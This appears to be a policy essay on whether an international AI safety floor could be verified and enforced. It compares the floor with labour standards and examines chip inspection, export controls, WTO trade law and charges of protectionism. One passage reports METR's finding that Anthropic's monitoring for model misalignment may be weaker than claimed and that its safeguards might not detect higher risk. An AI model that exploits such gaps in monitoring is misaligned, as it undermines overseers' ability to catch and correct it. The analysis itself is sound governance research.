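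*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) contrasts monitoring states, as international bodies do in aviation, shipping and finance, with the more intrusive option of inspecting large data centres, as nuclear inspectors do with reactors. When the International Atomic Energy Agency finds a violation, it can refer the case to the UN Security Council, but the United States and China could each veto any action against themselves. Trager and colleagues propose leaving enforcement to each country's trade law, which avoids the Council.

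### The game when harm crosses borders

In the game of two shirt-making countries, each gained 1 point by choosing low standards, whatever the other did. Suppose that they now develop AI, and that low safety standards also cause damage. Let *d* be the damage to the country that chooses them and *f* the damage to the other country. With invented values of *d* = 0.5 and *f* = 2.5, the payoffs become:

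| | B chooses high | B chooses low |
|---|---|---|
| **A chooses high** | 3, 3 | −1.5, 3.5 |
| **A chooses low** | 3.5, −1.5 | −1, −1 |

If B chooses low standards, for example, A gets 1 − 2.5 = −1.5 by choosing high and 2 − 0.5 − 2.5 = −1 by choosing low. Low is better for A by half a point, whatever B chooses, because A suffers the harm from B either way. In general, A gains 1 − *d* from low standards, so it complies alone if *d* is greater than 1 and free-rides if *d* is smaller, however much damage it does abroad.

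Cross-border harm makes each country care more about the other's choice. In the shirt game, each gained 1 point when both moved from low standards to high, but now each gains 4. A penalty on low standards has to be only a little over 0.5 points, rather than over 1. If A has high standards and B low, A can also offer B 1 point to raise them, which leaves A with 2 instead of −1.5 and B with 4 instead of 3.5. Governments seldom complained to the ILO about abuses that did not hurt their own citizens, but cross-border harm gives them a reason to behave differently over AI.

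The incentives are different for a catastrophe that could happen only once. Suppose that each country with low standards has a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster in which every country loses 20 points, and that low standards still bring a competitive gain of 1 point. If every other country keeps high standards, A's low standards raise the risk from zero to 10 per cent. A's expected loss is then 2 points, more than the 1 point it gains, so A keeps high standards even without a treaty.

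Now suppose ten other countries are already careless. The chance that at least one of them causes the disaster is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 per cent. If A were careless too, the chance would rise to about 69 per cent and A's expected loss would rise by only 0.7 points, so A chooses to be careless. With these numbers, carelessness becomes the better choice for A once seven others are careless. A floor might therefore need little enforcement if most countries already respected it, but it would keep losing members if most ignored it.

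Governments would have to believe these numbers, though. One that put the chance of disaster at 1 per cent would see an expected loss of at most 0.2 points and choose low standards every time. A government might also put the competitive gain at far more than 1 point if it thought the leader in AI would win the next war. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025), a preliminary working paper, argues that coordination on AI is much harder than it was on nuclear weapons. But its framework assumes that a country always gains by defecting, and the catastrophe example shows that this depends on how much harm the country fears for itself.

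### Five differences from labour

| | Labour standards | AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Who is harmed | Mostly workers in the country with low standards | People in that country and abroad |
| Whom inspectors must watch | Millions of workplaces | A few frontier developers, and potentially anyone who modifies a model they can download |
| Whether breaches are visible | Often, to the workers themselves | A missing test or report can be; a dangerous model may not be |
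| Who controls essential inputs | Nobody in particular | A few companies that design and make advanced chips |
| Whether powerful states accept inspection | They report to the ILO, but can avoid complaints by not ratifying | Neither the United States nor China has accepted foreign inspection of its frontier developers |

The small number of developers is a clear advantage. Labour inspectors in poor countries have far more workplaces than they can visit, whereas the EU's 36 evaluators have only a few frontier companies to examine. Each examination takes far more expertise than a workplace inspection, but a rich country could afford many times that number of evaluators.

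Labour standards are easier to enforce in one respect, because the workers they protect can often report violations themselves. A garment worker knows when her employer withholds her wages, and her union can file a complaint. The people an AI model may harm usually know nothing about how its developer tested it. The developer's employees do know, but many hold shares in the company and could lose money by speaking out. The EU has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, according to Gao, and may need it more than a labour inspectorate would.

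### What an inspector could check

Counting chips is the easiest part of verifying compliance with an AI safety floor. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how countries such as the United States and China might check each other's compliance with an agreement. Inspectors with access could immediately start visiting the data centres that each country declared, counting the chips and installing cameras to check that none left. Later, chips might report their own location by measuring how quickly they received replies from servers around the world, but a government that extracted a chip's secret key could fake that chip's location.

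Inspectors would next have to show that nobody was using the chips for a forbidden training run. One method is to account for each chip's working time. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors can confirm what the chips did for 7 million of those hours, only 200,000 remain, too few for a forbidden run needing 5 million. To confirm the records, inspectors could re-run a sample of the work and compare the results. The re-runs would require a data centre that both sides trusted with their secrets, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

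Another method is to limit the connections between chips. A group of 128 chips could have fast links to one another but a very slow link to the outside. The slow link could carry text answers to users, but the group could not efficiently join thousands of others to train a large model. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing technology. They also describe a secure processor that could sit beside each chip and check its work, and estimate that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years.

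Most of their other methods would need years of research, but they conclude that countries with the political will could probably verify many agreements soon, because physical inspections can often make up for missing technology. Political will matters a great deal here, as it does for the ILO, which works much better with a government that lets its officials in.

All these methods can reveal where the chips are and what they are doing. A safety floor would also have to cover the models trained on them, and the evidence is less encouraging there. In October 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as of July. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but it attributed the low risk mainly to the models not being capable enough to do such harm, and less to Anthropic's safeguards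 and training.

METR called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk if there was one. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. If an expert reviewer with the developer's cooperation could not settle the question, an inspector facing a reluctant developer would do no better. METR's main reason for reassurance will also disappear as models improve.

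An early floor would therefore work better if it required things an inspector can confirm. A regulator can establish whether a developer ran the required tests, reported an incident within the deadline and kept the model's weights secure. These duties resemble the requirements for pay slips and fire exits that ILO monitors checked in Cambodia. They are worth having, but a company could meet all of them and still release a dangerous model.

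### Few developers, scarce chips

The optimistic case for enforcement is that a handful of governments could in principle refuse advanced AI chips to any country without adequate safety rules. Nvidia designs most of these chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of them, and both companies depend on machines from ASML in the Netherlands. Governments have no similar leverage over clothing production, because nobody controls the world's supply of sewing machines.

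The allies that control this supply already coordinate, though for other reasons. The US-led *Pax Silica Declaration* commits governments to "mutual prosperity, technological progress, and economic security" and to reliable AI supply chains. These governments might be reluctant to cut off a good customer over its incident-reporting law.

Control over chips also matters less if developers can train dangerous models with fewer of them, and training methods keep improving. Developers can spread a training run over several sites, too. Scher and Thiergart warn that data centres with perhaps 5,000 chips each could jointly carry out a large run, so inspectors might have to monitor even fairly small ones. AI would then be more like the garment industry, where production is spread over many sites.

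Open-weight models are a harder problem because anyone can download one, run it on their own machines and train it further to remove its safeguards. Using a model takes far less computing power than building it, so refusing chips to a country would not stop people there from using a model that someone else had released. The developer could not recall the copies either. A floor would therefore have to apply before release, and every country with a capable developer would have to enforce it. If one country did not, the import bans in Trager and colleagues' design would keep a model released there out of legal products but not away from criminals.

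A large training run would be harder to hide than a small one, because it needs many chips and a great deal of electricity. But Scher and Thiergart expect that a government determined to cheat would spread the work over hidden sites. They would rather track chips from the factory than search for secret data centres. Tracking works best for new chips, since inspectors would have to find the existing ones first.

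The United States has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China since 2022 because of military and technological rivalry. A threat to withhold chips is weaker against a country that already cannot buy the best ones, just as a threat to withdraw tariff preferences is weak against a country that has none. The restrictions also give China more reason to make its own chips, as Huawei already does. An offer of more chips in return for verified safety rules might still appeal to China, as the extra quota did to Cambodia, but the United States would have to be willing to sell them.

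Chinese participants in the debate have also taken the restrictions as evidence about American motives. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), written mainly by Chinese researchers, objects to export controls and "technological blockades" and calls for a framework centred on the UN. If the United States now called its chip controls a safety measure, China would have some reason to think that their purpose had not changed.

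### What a home government can compel

A developer's own government can act much faster than any treaty organisation. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned on 1 July, 19 days later, which is less time than it can take to appoint an ILO commission of inquiry. OpenAI also limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request.

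So the United States can already make its developers stop offering a model, and it has done so without a new law or an international inspector. Scher and Thiergart point out that if chip controls and strong security kept frontier development inside the United States, the government could control it through domestic rules alone, at least for a while. On that view, a floor would need very few governments, perhaps only one.

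But the June order was discretionary and not based on any common standard. An executive order from the same month called for a voluntary framework for early government access to new models and expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement, but an October analysis in Lawfare described the result as a licensing system in practice. In early November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Other governments therefore cannot tell what a model must do to pass, or whether the United States would treat a favoured company more leniently. Export controls are also designed to keep technology from foreigners, so the United States could use them to cut off an ally as easily as to protect one.

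Nobody has comparable power over the US government. Trager and colleagues would let home regulators inspect leading developers, partly because an international inspector might learn valuable secrets and pass them on. This makes their design more acceptable to the US and China, but each would have to trust the other's regulator. The international organisation could check that China had a regulator with suitable powers, for example, but it might not see enough to know whether that regulator had been lenient with a Chinese company.

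Nuclear inspection is a weaker precedent for AI than its supporters suggest. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons must accept inspections of their nuclear material. The five recognised nuclear powers, including the United States and China, choose which of their civilian sites to open to inspectors. An AI treaty modelled on this would exempt the countries where most frontier development takes place. The United States accepted a similarly one-sided arrangement for labour, under a mechanism that has so far investigated only Mexican workplaces.

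Chinese experts may be willing to discuss verification. The World Internet Conference report of November 2026, which had contributors from Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent, recommends coordinated checks so that countries can compare and track whether developers keep their safety commitments. But the report does not represent any government's position, and it leaves out military AI, where both countries have the most to hide.

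### Are governments and companies already weakening AI rules?

The EU has postponed its AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI inside products that the EU already regulates. Worry about competitiveness was one reason, but the technical standards that companies needed were also late. The EU did not postpone its powers over general-purpose models, which matter most for a safety floor, and it began using those powers within weeks.

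The United States looks closer to a race. Trump opposes federal legislation, and his AI task force is meant to prevent "overregulation", according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026), relaying a report in the *Wall Street Journal*. Yet the same administration made Anthropic withdraw two models. It seems to want few rules for US companies but also the freedom to overrule those companies, and fear of foreign competition explains only the wish for few rules.

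Companies provide more direct evidence. OpenAI wrote in its 2025 Preparedness Framework, which governs its safety testing, that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, and that it would publicly acknowledge any such change. The *New York Times* later reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months before the Hugging Face hack. Duball adds, citing company emails seen by the newspaper, that executives had called for faster testing, which then went ahead without adequate security checks. A company may hurry for many reasons, but the 2025 policy explicitly gives a competitor's lower standards as a possible reason for OpenAI to relax its own.

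These are single cases, and none has had a statistical test like the one that found no race to the bottom among exporting countries. A convincing test would have to show that governments loosen their AI rules after their rivals do, and the rules are too new for that. Governments may also compete by not adopting rules, which is harder to spot than a repeal. In September a British parliamentary committee called for a dedicated AI bill, but Burnham has indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter (2026). Delegates in Berne hesitated to ban white phosphorus for much the same reason.

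## Would world trade law allow import limits based on AI safety?

Suppose a group of governments agreed on an AI safety floor and banned AI imports from states that refused to enforce it. Any WTO member that lost sales could challenge the ban. The group would then have to defend a production-method rule, which judges a product by how it was made. A shirt made with forced labour can look exactly like one made without it, and two AI models can give the same answers even if only one developer tested its model for dangerous abilities.

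Some duties in a safety floor would raise this problem more than others. A ban on models that help people make biological weapons concerns what the model does, which a regulator could check by testing a copy. Duties to report incidents or guard the model's weights concern the developer's conduct, which can't be detected in the product.

### Which agreement covers AI?

WTO agreements treat goods and services separately, and AI blurs the boundary between them, as Chen (2025) argues in *AI, Job Displacement, and the WTO*.

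| What the foreign company sells | Agreement that probably applies |
|---|---|
| A robot or car containing AI | GATT and, for technical rules, the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT Agreement) |
| A cloud service that runs a model for customers | General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) |
| A model that customers download | Unsettled, because members have not agreed whether a download is a good or a service |
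| A tyre that engineers designed with AI | GATT, but probably not the TBT Agreement |

Whether an AI system counts as a good or a service can decide a case. The GATT forbids most bans on importing any good. Under the GATS, which covers services, a member has to admit foreign suppliers and treat them as well as its own only in the sectors it has promised to open. A country that made no promise on computer services could therefore exclude a foreign AI service more easily than a foreign robot, as long as it treated all foreign countries alike.

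Governments have mostly avoided the question. The TBT Agreement covers only goods, but *Navigating the AI Frontier in International Trade Law* (da Fonseca Azevedo, 2024) found that WTO members notify AI rules under it anyway. The EU filed its AI Act under a code for information technology, and Kenya filed a code of practice for AI under the customs heading for electrical machinery.

### Equal treatment

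A ban on AI from uncertified states would almost certainly break the basic WTO rules on goods, because the most-favoured-nation rule forbids admitting a robot from one member while refusing a similar robot from another.

An early case of this kind concerned labour costs. Belgium made employers pay for family allowances and charged a levy on imported goods bought by public bodies unless the exporting country had a similar scheme. Norway and Denmark complained that Belgium had exempted several other countries but not them. In 1952 a GATT panel found that the levy broke the rules and was also hard to reconcile with the "spirit" of the agreement.

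Equal treatment applies only to "like" products, so a government could argue that safe and unsafe AI are not alike. Shang and Du, in *Disciplining Artificial Intelligence Policies*, think that differences in consumers' preferences might support this argument. A hospital choosing diagnostic software may well care how the developer tested it. Most chatbot users don't know how the chatbot was tested, so their preferences would be harder to prove. Even if the argument succeeded, the GATT's separate rule against import bans would still apply, so a government would probably need an exception.

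### Technical rules and international standards

Before considering exceptions, a panel would ask whether the TBT Agreement applied. A mandatory rule counts as a "technical regulation" if it applies to an identifiable product and sets out that product's characteristics or related production methods. A limit on what a robot's software may do would probably qualify, but a duty to guard the developer's servers might not, because it has little connection with the robot. In a case about seal products, the WTO's appeal court, the Appellate Body, said the question of where to draw this line raised "important systemic issues" and left it open.

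If the TBT Agreement applies, a government may not discriminate or restrict trade more than it needs to. It must also base its rules on relevant international standards, unless they would be ineffective or inappropriate. A rule that follows such a standard and serves certain purposes, including safety and national security, is presumed not to be an unnecessary obstacle to trade unless a challenger shows otherwise.

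Baetens, Hoekman and Mavroidis (2022), in *Production Requirements and WTO Rules*, a report for the Dutch government, conclude that international standards reduce the legal uncertainty around production requirements, though they add that the WTO has never clearly defined what counts as an international standard. This reduction in uncertainty is the clearest legal reason to agree on an AI standard before restricting imports.

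A document written by an international organisation is not automatically a standard in the TBT sense. Australia relied on guidelines under the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty to defend its plain cigarette packets, but the panel decided that the guidelines did not qualify. The body that writes the standard must also be open to all WTO members, so an AI organisation that admitted new members only by invitation could fail this test, even if its technical work was excellent.

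The main existing candidate for setting standards that import rules could follow is a joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). By 2024 it had published 31 AI standards and was working on 36 more. Membership is open, but da Fonseca Azevedo notes that Africa, Latin America, the Middle East and South Asia have few representatives. Many of the standards are guidelines that leave governments a lot of discretion, so it is hard to show that a particular import rule follows them.

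The presumption does not excuse discrimination. It also does not cover services, so a standard would give more protection to a rule on imported robots than to a ban on a foreign cloud service.

### Exceptions for morals, health and prison labour

A government that breaks the GATT can still defend itself under Article XX, which lists acceptable reasons for restricting trade. The GATS has a similar but shorter list.

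The most natural defence of an import limit based on AI safety is that it is "necessary" to protect human life or health. This defence is harder to use for labour standards, because the people at risk are usually workers in another country, whereas an unsafe model can injure people in the country that restricts it. In 2024 and 2025, panels on the EU's treatment of palm oil biofuels looked for a sufficient connection between the regulating country and activity abroad, and found one in climate change, since emissions in Indonesia and Malaysia also affect Europe (Vidigal and Donoghue 2025, *Trade Commitments, Legitimate Regulation, and Extraterritoriality*). A government could make much the same argument about a model that criminals anywhere can use.

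It is hard to show that a limit is "necessary", though, because the challenger can propose an alternative that protects people just as well and restricts trade less, such as testing each model instead of banning a whole country's AI. The importing government would then have to explain why such tests were not good enough. It might reply that nobody can yet establish a model's safety by testing alone, but that would make its own certificates look less convincing.

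Protecting public morals is a broader defence. In the leading case, Antigua and Barbuda challenged American bans on internet gambling. The panel defined public morals as a community's or nation's "standards of right and wrong conduct" and gave each government some freedom to define those standards for itself. In 2005 the Appellate Body accepted that the bans were necessary to protect public morals. The United States still lost, because it had not shown that it applied the bans equally to foreign and American companies that took bets on horse races.

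Labour lawyers think the public morals exception already covers fundamental rights at work. ILAW Network's *Recognising the ILO Fundamental Labour Rights at the WTO* (2022), a memorandum by lawyers who represent workers, notes that by then every government that had tried to persuade a panel that its concern was a moral one had succeeded. To show such a concern, a government could cite opinion surveys or its own laws against forced labour, for example.

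But a moral concern does not justify every measure. The United States defended its tariffs on Chinese goods as a response to technology theft. In 2020 a panel accepted that such theft offended American morals. It still ruled against the tariffs because the United States had not explained how taxing the goods it had chosen would help. The forced-labour tariffs of 2026 could face the same objection.

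The GATT's exception for prison-made goods is the only one that mentions working conditions, and a government that uses it doesn't have to show that the restriction is necessary. Lawyers disagree about whether it could extend to other forced labour. The exception can't be used for AI, and the GATS has no equivalent, but it shows that the GATT never completely excluded rules about how products are made.

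### The "disguised restriction" test

Even a measure with a good purpose must satisfy Article XX's opening condition. A government may not apply the measure in a way that discriminates arbitrarily or unjustifiably between countries where the same conditions prevail, or that amounts to a "disguised restriction on international trade".

WTO rulings have made little separate use of the phrase "disguised restriction", though it seems made for accusations of protectionism. In a 1996 case about petrol, the Appellate Body said that a disguised restriction could include arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination. Vidigal and Donoghue find that later rulings concentrated on discrimination and never examined the phrase in substance. A country that suspects protectionism therefore does better to look for unequal treatment than to try to prove a motive.

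### How the United States lost and then won over shrimp

The most useful precedent for an import ban based on AI safety is a dispute over protecting sea turtles from drowning in shrimp nets. Under a 1989 law, the United States banned wild-caught shrimp from countries it had not certified. To be certified, a country with sea turtles in its waters usually had to make its trawlers use a device that lets turtles escape. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand challenged the ban.

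In 1991 and 1994, GATT panels rejected American bans on tuna from countries whose fishing methods killed too many dolphins, although GATT members never adopted either ruling. The 1991 panel feared that if the GATT allowed such bans, it would give legal security only to trade between countries with identical rules. The first shrimp panel took a similar view.

The Appellate Body disagreed in October 1998. It held that Article XX could cover a measure that makes market access depend on another country's policies, and it accepted that the ban helped conserve an exhaustible natural resource. The United States had a connection with the turtles because some migrate through American waters. But the ban failed Article XX's opening condition because of how the United States had applied it.

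The United States kept the law and rewrote the guidelines for applying it. Malaysia challenged the new version, and in October 2001 the Appellate Body ruled for the United States.

| Problem in 1998 | What the United States changed | What an AI ban might need |
|---|---|---|
| Other countries had to adopt essentially the American programme | It accepted different programmes that were comparably effective | Room for different laws that achieve the same level of safety |
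| It refused shrimp from uncertified countries even if the boat had used the device | It admitted those shipments | A way for a safe developer in an uncertified state to qualify |
| It negotiated seriously with some countries but not with those that complained | It pursued an agreement with countries around the Indian Ocean | A serious offer of talks to every country affected |
| Countries had no formal hearing, written reasons or appeal | It introduced a fairer and more open procedure | Reasons for each refusal and a chance to contest it |

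Malaysia argued that the United States should have concluded an agreement before restricting imports. The Appellate Body required only a serious, good-faith effort to negotiate one, because otherwise any one country could have blocked the measure by refusing to sign.

### A ban on AI from uncertified states

Jurisdictional certification has the same basic design as the shrimp law, because it judges states and not companies. A panel might go through a ban on uncertified states' AI like this:

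1. The ban treats WTO members differently and blocks imports, so it breaks the GATT for goods. For services, it breaks the most-favoured-nation rule and perhaps promises of market access.
2. The importing countries say that the ban protects life and health. This is plausible for a model that could help someone attack a hospital. It is weaker for a tyre that a model helped to design, because keeping out the tyre makes nobody safer directly.
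3. The challenger proposes less restrictive alternatives, such as independent audits of individual developers.
4. The panel looks for the faults in the shrimp case, including the exclusion of developers that already meet the standard.

At the last step, the law conflicts with the certificate's design. The certificate puts pressure on a government because all its companies lose market access together if the state is uncertified. If a careful developer in an uncertified state can qualify on its own, its government has less reason to adopt the floor. The importing countries could answer that a developer needs a regulator to monitor it after the sale, so conditions in certified and uncertified states are not the same. This argument is reasonable, but no panel has considered it for AI.

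Aviation inspired jurisdictional certification, but it is little help as a precedent here because the GATS largely excludes airlines' rights to fly between countries. A government that bars another country's airlines therefore usually doesn't have to pass these tests.

Baetens and colleagues recommend including procedural duties in production requirements because adjudicators have less room to interpret these duties. The duties that an inspector could most easily confirm, such as running specified tests, would therefore also be the easiest to defend at the WTO.

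### Why labour lawyers want to rely on the ILO

An importing country looks less arbitrary if an outside body has decided who broke the rules. ILAW Network proposed that WTO members adopt this idea through an "authoritative interpretation" of the morals exceptions. A trade restriction would count as necessary and non-discriminatory if it related to findings by the ILO's supervisory bodies. A narrower version would recognise only recommendations from a commission of inquiry or the Conference, as with Myanmar.

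This would partly address the fear that large importers would choose their targets, but the proposal would still let a country punish Myanmar even if the ILO had taken no action against another state with equally bad practices. The ILO's choice of cases would then matter far more, and governments would probably fight harder over it.

The proposal would need the support of three-quarters of WTO members, which meant 123 of 163 when the memorandum appeared. In practice, members decide by consensus, and they have never adopted an authoritative interpretation of any WTO agreement. The countries that defeated the social clause could also block this proposal.

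There is no equivalent of the ILO's findings for AI. An international body could provide one by publishing a standard, assessing countries against it and giving its reasons. Its assessments would not bind a WTO panel, but they would help an importing country show that it had not simply written the rules to suit its own developers.

### The security exception

Governments that restrict AI often prefer to cite national security, because Article XXI of the GATT lets a country take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests. The action must relate to one of several listed circumstances, such as the supply of a military or a "war or other emergency in international relations". The GATS has a similar clause.

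The United States maintains that each country judges for itself whether the security exception applies, but WTO panels have disagreed. In 2019 a panel accepted Russia's limits on goods crossing its territory from Ukraine, but only after deciding for itself that an emergency existed. It largely let Russia judge whether the measures were necessary, provided Russia acted in good faith. In 2020 another panel accepted that Saudi Arabia faced an emergency in its relations with Qatar, but saw no plausible link between Saudi security and the country's failure to prosecute a broadcaster for pirating Qatari television.

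Shang and Du expected the security exception to protect many AI sanctions. One example was limits on surveillance technology for Hong Kong, where they thought political tensions were probably serious enough to qualify. But in a later dispute over American labels for Hong Kong goods, a panel found that those tensions did not amount to an emergency. The United States also lost several cases over steel and aluminium tariffs that it had defended on security grounds.

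A general worry about unsafe AI would therefore be hard to fit under this exception in peacetime. A ban on an adversary's military AI would be more likely to qualify. A threat could become serious enough to count as an emergency, but a safety floor is supposed to work before that happens.

Limits on exports raise the same questions. China complained to the WTO in December 2022 about American controls on advanced chips, calling them a "disguised restriction on trade". The United States replied that the WTO could not review a matter of national security. The case has not reached a panel. Jaffe (2026), in *Export Controls Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*, considers the legal question surprisingly close. The answer matters for any safety floor that relies on withholding chips.

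### What governments have said about AI rules at the WTO

So far governments have discussed AI rules in WTO committees but have not argued over them before a dispute panel. The EU notified its draft AI Act to the Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT) Committee in November 2021. In March 2022, China objected that the definition of an AI system was too broad and asked the EU to remove regulators' access to source code. The EU replied that its definition drew on work at the OECD and that regulators would need to give reasons before seeing any code. China later questioned the Act's penalties and its procedures for checking compliance.

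These objections were about high-risk systems, since the 2021 draft had no special duties for general-purpose models. The final Act still lets regulators see source code under certain conditions. Da Fonseca Azevedo counted about 500 measures on digital products that WTO members had notified by July 2024, 51 of which had drawn formal concerns from other members. The discussions she examined were fairly superficial, and governments often settled their differences privately.

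Such talks can still help, because a government can change a draft more easily than a law. In the Goods Council, a different WTO body, members reported 35 per cent of 241 trade concerns as fully or partly resolved between 1995 and May 2026, according to the WTO's *Goods Council agrees to modernize notification reporting, reviews trade concerns* (2026).

### What is a legal victory worth?

The Appellate Body, which decided the shrimp case, has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019, when it fell below the three members it needs for a case. When 132 WTO members asked again in November 2026 to start filling the seats, the United States argued that the body had invented rights and obligations that WTO members never agreed to, the WTO reports. A government that loses a case over an AI ban could therefore keep the ban by appealing. A challenger that loses could also appeal, which would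 deny the importing country a final ruling that its ban was lawful.

Some WTO members have set up a substitute in which arbitrators hear appeals in disputes between them. China and the EU both take part, so a dispute between them over the AI Act could still end in a binding decision. The United States does not take part. In October, WTO members discussed making panel rulings final, but they have not agreed on any reform.

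Brazil is now testing what remains of the WTO's dispute system by asking for a panel on two sets of American duties, including the 12.5 per cent forced-labour tariff. The United States blocked the first request in November, but under WTO rules it cannot block a second request alone. If Brazil wins, the United States could still appeal to the WTO's appeals court, which has no judges.

Even when the court worked, a small country could win a case and gain little. After Antigua won the gambling case, the United States did not open its market to Antigua's betting sites. An arbitrator let Antigua retaliate by up to $21 million a year, but such a small country had few ways to pressure the United States.

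Delay would matter more for AI than it did for shrimp. The shrimp dispute lasted five years from the first complaint to the final ruling, and WTO remedies normally don't compensate companies for sales they have already lost. A government could win a case over a developer's model long after customers had stopped wanting it.

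## Would an AI safety floor be seen as protectionism?

Developing countries defeated the social clause by refusing to negotiate, because they suspected it was protectionist. They never had to prove that in a legal case. An AI safety floor could fail for the same reason, even if its supporters had a good legal defence at the WTO. Governments and think tanks already accuse one another of using digital rules to protect their own companies or hold others back, though most of these complaints are about privacy, competition, online content or chips, and few are about requirements to test AI models.

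### The accusations so far

American complaints about EU tech rules mostly concern competition and content. In July, *US lawmakers urge Trump to act against EU tech rules* (Foo, 2026) reported that 25 lawmakers had asked President Trump to respond to European digital policies that they said unfairly targeted American companies. They objected to the Digital Markets Act, which limits how the largest platforms can favour their own services, and the Digital Services Act, which deals with illegal and harmful content, according to *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

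Three days later Trump announced a trade investigation of the EU and predicted a "substantial" tariff. The EU had just fined Google €890 million for steering users towards its own services, and Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies, as Superville and Binkley report in *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices* (2026).

Trump regards a competition fine as robbery, and he may well say the same of a safety fine under the EU's AI Act. The Act's duties on the most capable models fall largely on American developers, and the European Commission gained the power to fine them nine days after his announcement. A fine for favouring one's own app store has little to do with whether an AI model can help someone make a weapon, but that distinction might not protect the Act for long.

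Vice-President JD Vance came closer to criticising safety duties themselves at an AI summit in Paris in February 2025. He suggested that when a huge established company asks for safety regulation, governments should ask whether the regulation would benefit the public or the company. His complaint that such rules protect big companies from small ones has some force, because a fixed testing cost hurts a start-up more. Vance was also speaking for the country with the most leading developers, which has the most to lose from other governments' rules.

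*How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South*, a paper from the Washington think tank ITIF, calls the spread of EU digital rules "regulatory imperialism". It argues that the EU uses access to its market to make poorer countries copy its rules on privacy, competition, content and AI, without giving them a say. The companies it defends are mostly American, and part of its evidence is Meta's and Amazon's own forecasts of what they will add to the Indonesian and Malaysian economies.

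ITIF's cost figures mostly concern privacy, and some are weak even there. It cites a study that attributes a 9.1 per cent fall in South Africa's gross output between 2013 and 2018 to data restrictions, but the EU's privacy law only took effect in May 2018, near the end of that period. On AI, ITIF mainly complains that companies have delayed products in Europe and that Brazil, Peru and Turkey are drafting or passing laws similar to the EU's. None of this measures the cost of testing a frontier model.

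Its account of EU privacy certificates is more relevant to a safety floor. The EU lets personal data flow freely to a foreign country once the Commission certifies that the country's privacy law is "essentially equivalent" to the EU's. Of the 16 certificates ITIF counted in 2025, only Argentina's and Uruguay's went to countries in the Global South. Kenya, which had borrowed heavily from the EU's law with the EU's encouragement, was still waiting for one. ITIF cites a study in which countries with a certificate had up to 14 per cent more digital trade.

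Jurisdictional certification could produce the same grievance over AI. A country might pay to adopt the floor, wait years for its certificate, and meanwhile lose sales to countries that already had one. Its complaint would be fair even if nobody had intended the floor to be protectionist.

### Fears of exclusion

China's main objection is to American controls on advanced chips, which it has called a disguised restriction on trade. In July, President Xi Jinping warned of a "new historical injustice" in AI. Analysts linked the phrase to a Chinese account of what the country suffered by falling behind in earlier technological revolutions, according to CNA's *Xi Jinping warns of ‘new historical injustice’ in AI* (2026). China's objection is to the chip controls rather than to safety testing, but several designs for a floor would use chips to enforce it. China would then see the floor as the same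 kind of trade restriction, now justified by safety.

China also has its own AI models to promote abroad. In June, *China pitches free AI for the developing world* (Stan, 2026) reported that China's top diplomat was calling for a global AI cooperation organisation while the G7, a group of rich democracies, discussed "trusted partner" access to American models. A safety floor that made open-weight models harder to release would hurt Chinese companies, which publish many of the best ones.

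Pakistan has made the most direct accusation against AI safety policy. Its foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, told the UN Security Council in September that a safety agenda could become a strategy of technological exclusion if a few countries set the pace of frontier AI and restricted everyone else. Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026) also reports that he wanted guardrails and human control over AI, though he did not trust a handful of "companies or capitals" to write the rules. Pakistan is a founding member of the organisation China has since set up, so its position also suits China, its ally.

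At the same meeting, the Democratic Republic of Congo's foreign minister, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, said that developing countries should not simply receive standards they had little part in writing (Dunya News, *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance*, 2026). *AI and the Global South* (Danish, 2026) similarly argues for flexible national rules and a larger role for developing countries in international ones. Danish works for the South Centre, which answers to developing-country governments, but was not writing on its behalf.

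### Who would pay?

On direct costs alone, a safety floor for frontier models would be hard to describe as rich countries protecting themselves from poor ones. The social clause would have put most of its costs on low-wage exporters, whereas the floor would put most of its direct costs on a few American and Chinese companies, which can afford them. If the floor protected anyone from foreign competition, it might be Europe's smaller AI companies.

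Poorer countries could still pay indirectly if developers raised their prices to cover the cost of testing. Fees for testing adapted products would burden small companies most, because a test costs about the same whether a product has a hundred customers or a million.

Poorer countries could also lose access to new open-weight models. Users can remove a model's safeguards after downloading it, so a developer might satisfy the floor only by keeping the model on its own servers and charging for access. A company in Nairobi that now runs a free model on its own machines would have to rent one. It would also need a reliable internet connection. According to Danish, only 23 per cent of people in low-income countries use the internet, compared with 94 per cent in high-income ones.

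Countries that hope to build their own frontier models later would face a testing bill before they had many customers. Without such models, they can either adopt foreign AI that its home government might withhold, or limit their use of AI and risk falling behind for good (Uppsala University, 2026). The Uppsala memo recommends that mid-sized economies pool their computing power, energy, talent and data to build competitive models. A floor would make that project more expensive in its most fragile years.

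### Three countries and two floors

The size of these costs depends heavily on what the floor covers, as an example with three invented countries can show.

The hypothetical country of Arden hosts a frontier developer that releases four new models and sells $10 billion of AI services a year. Belmar has 200 small companies that adapt open-weight models for clinics and farms. Each company has one product and sells $1 million of it a year, mostly abroad. Corva has no AI companies and buys $80 million of AI services a year from Arden and $20 million from Belmar.

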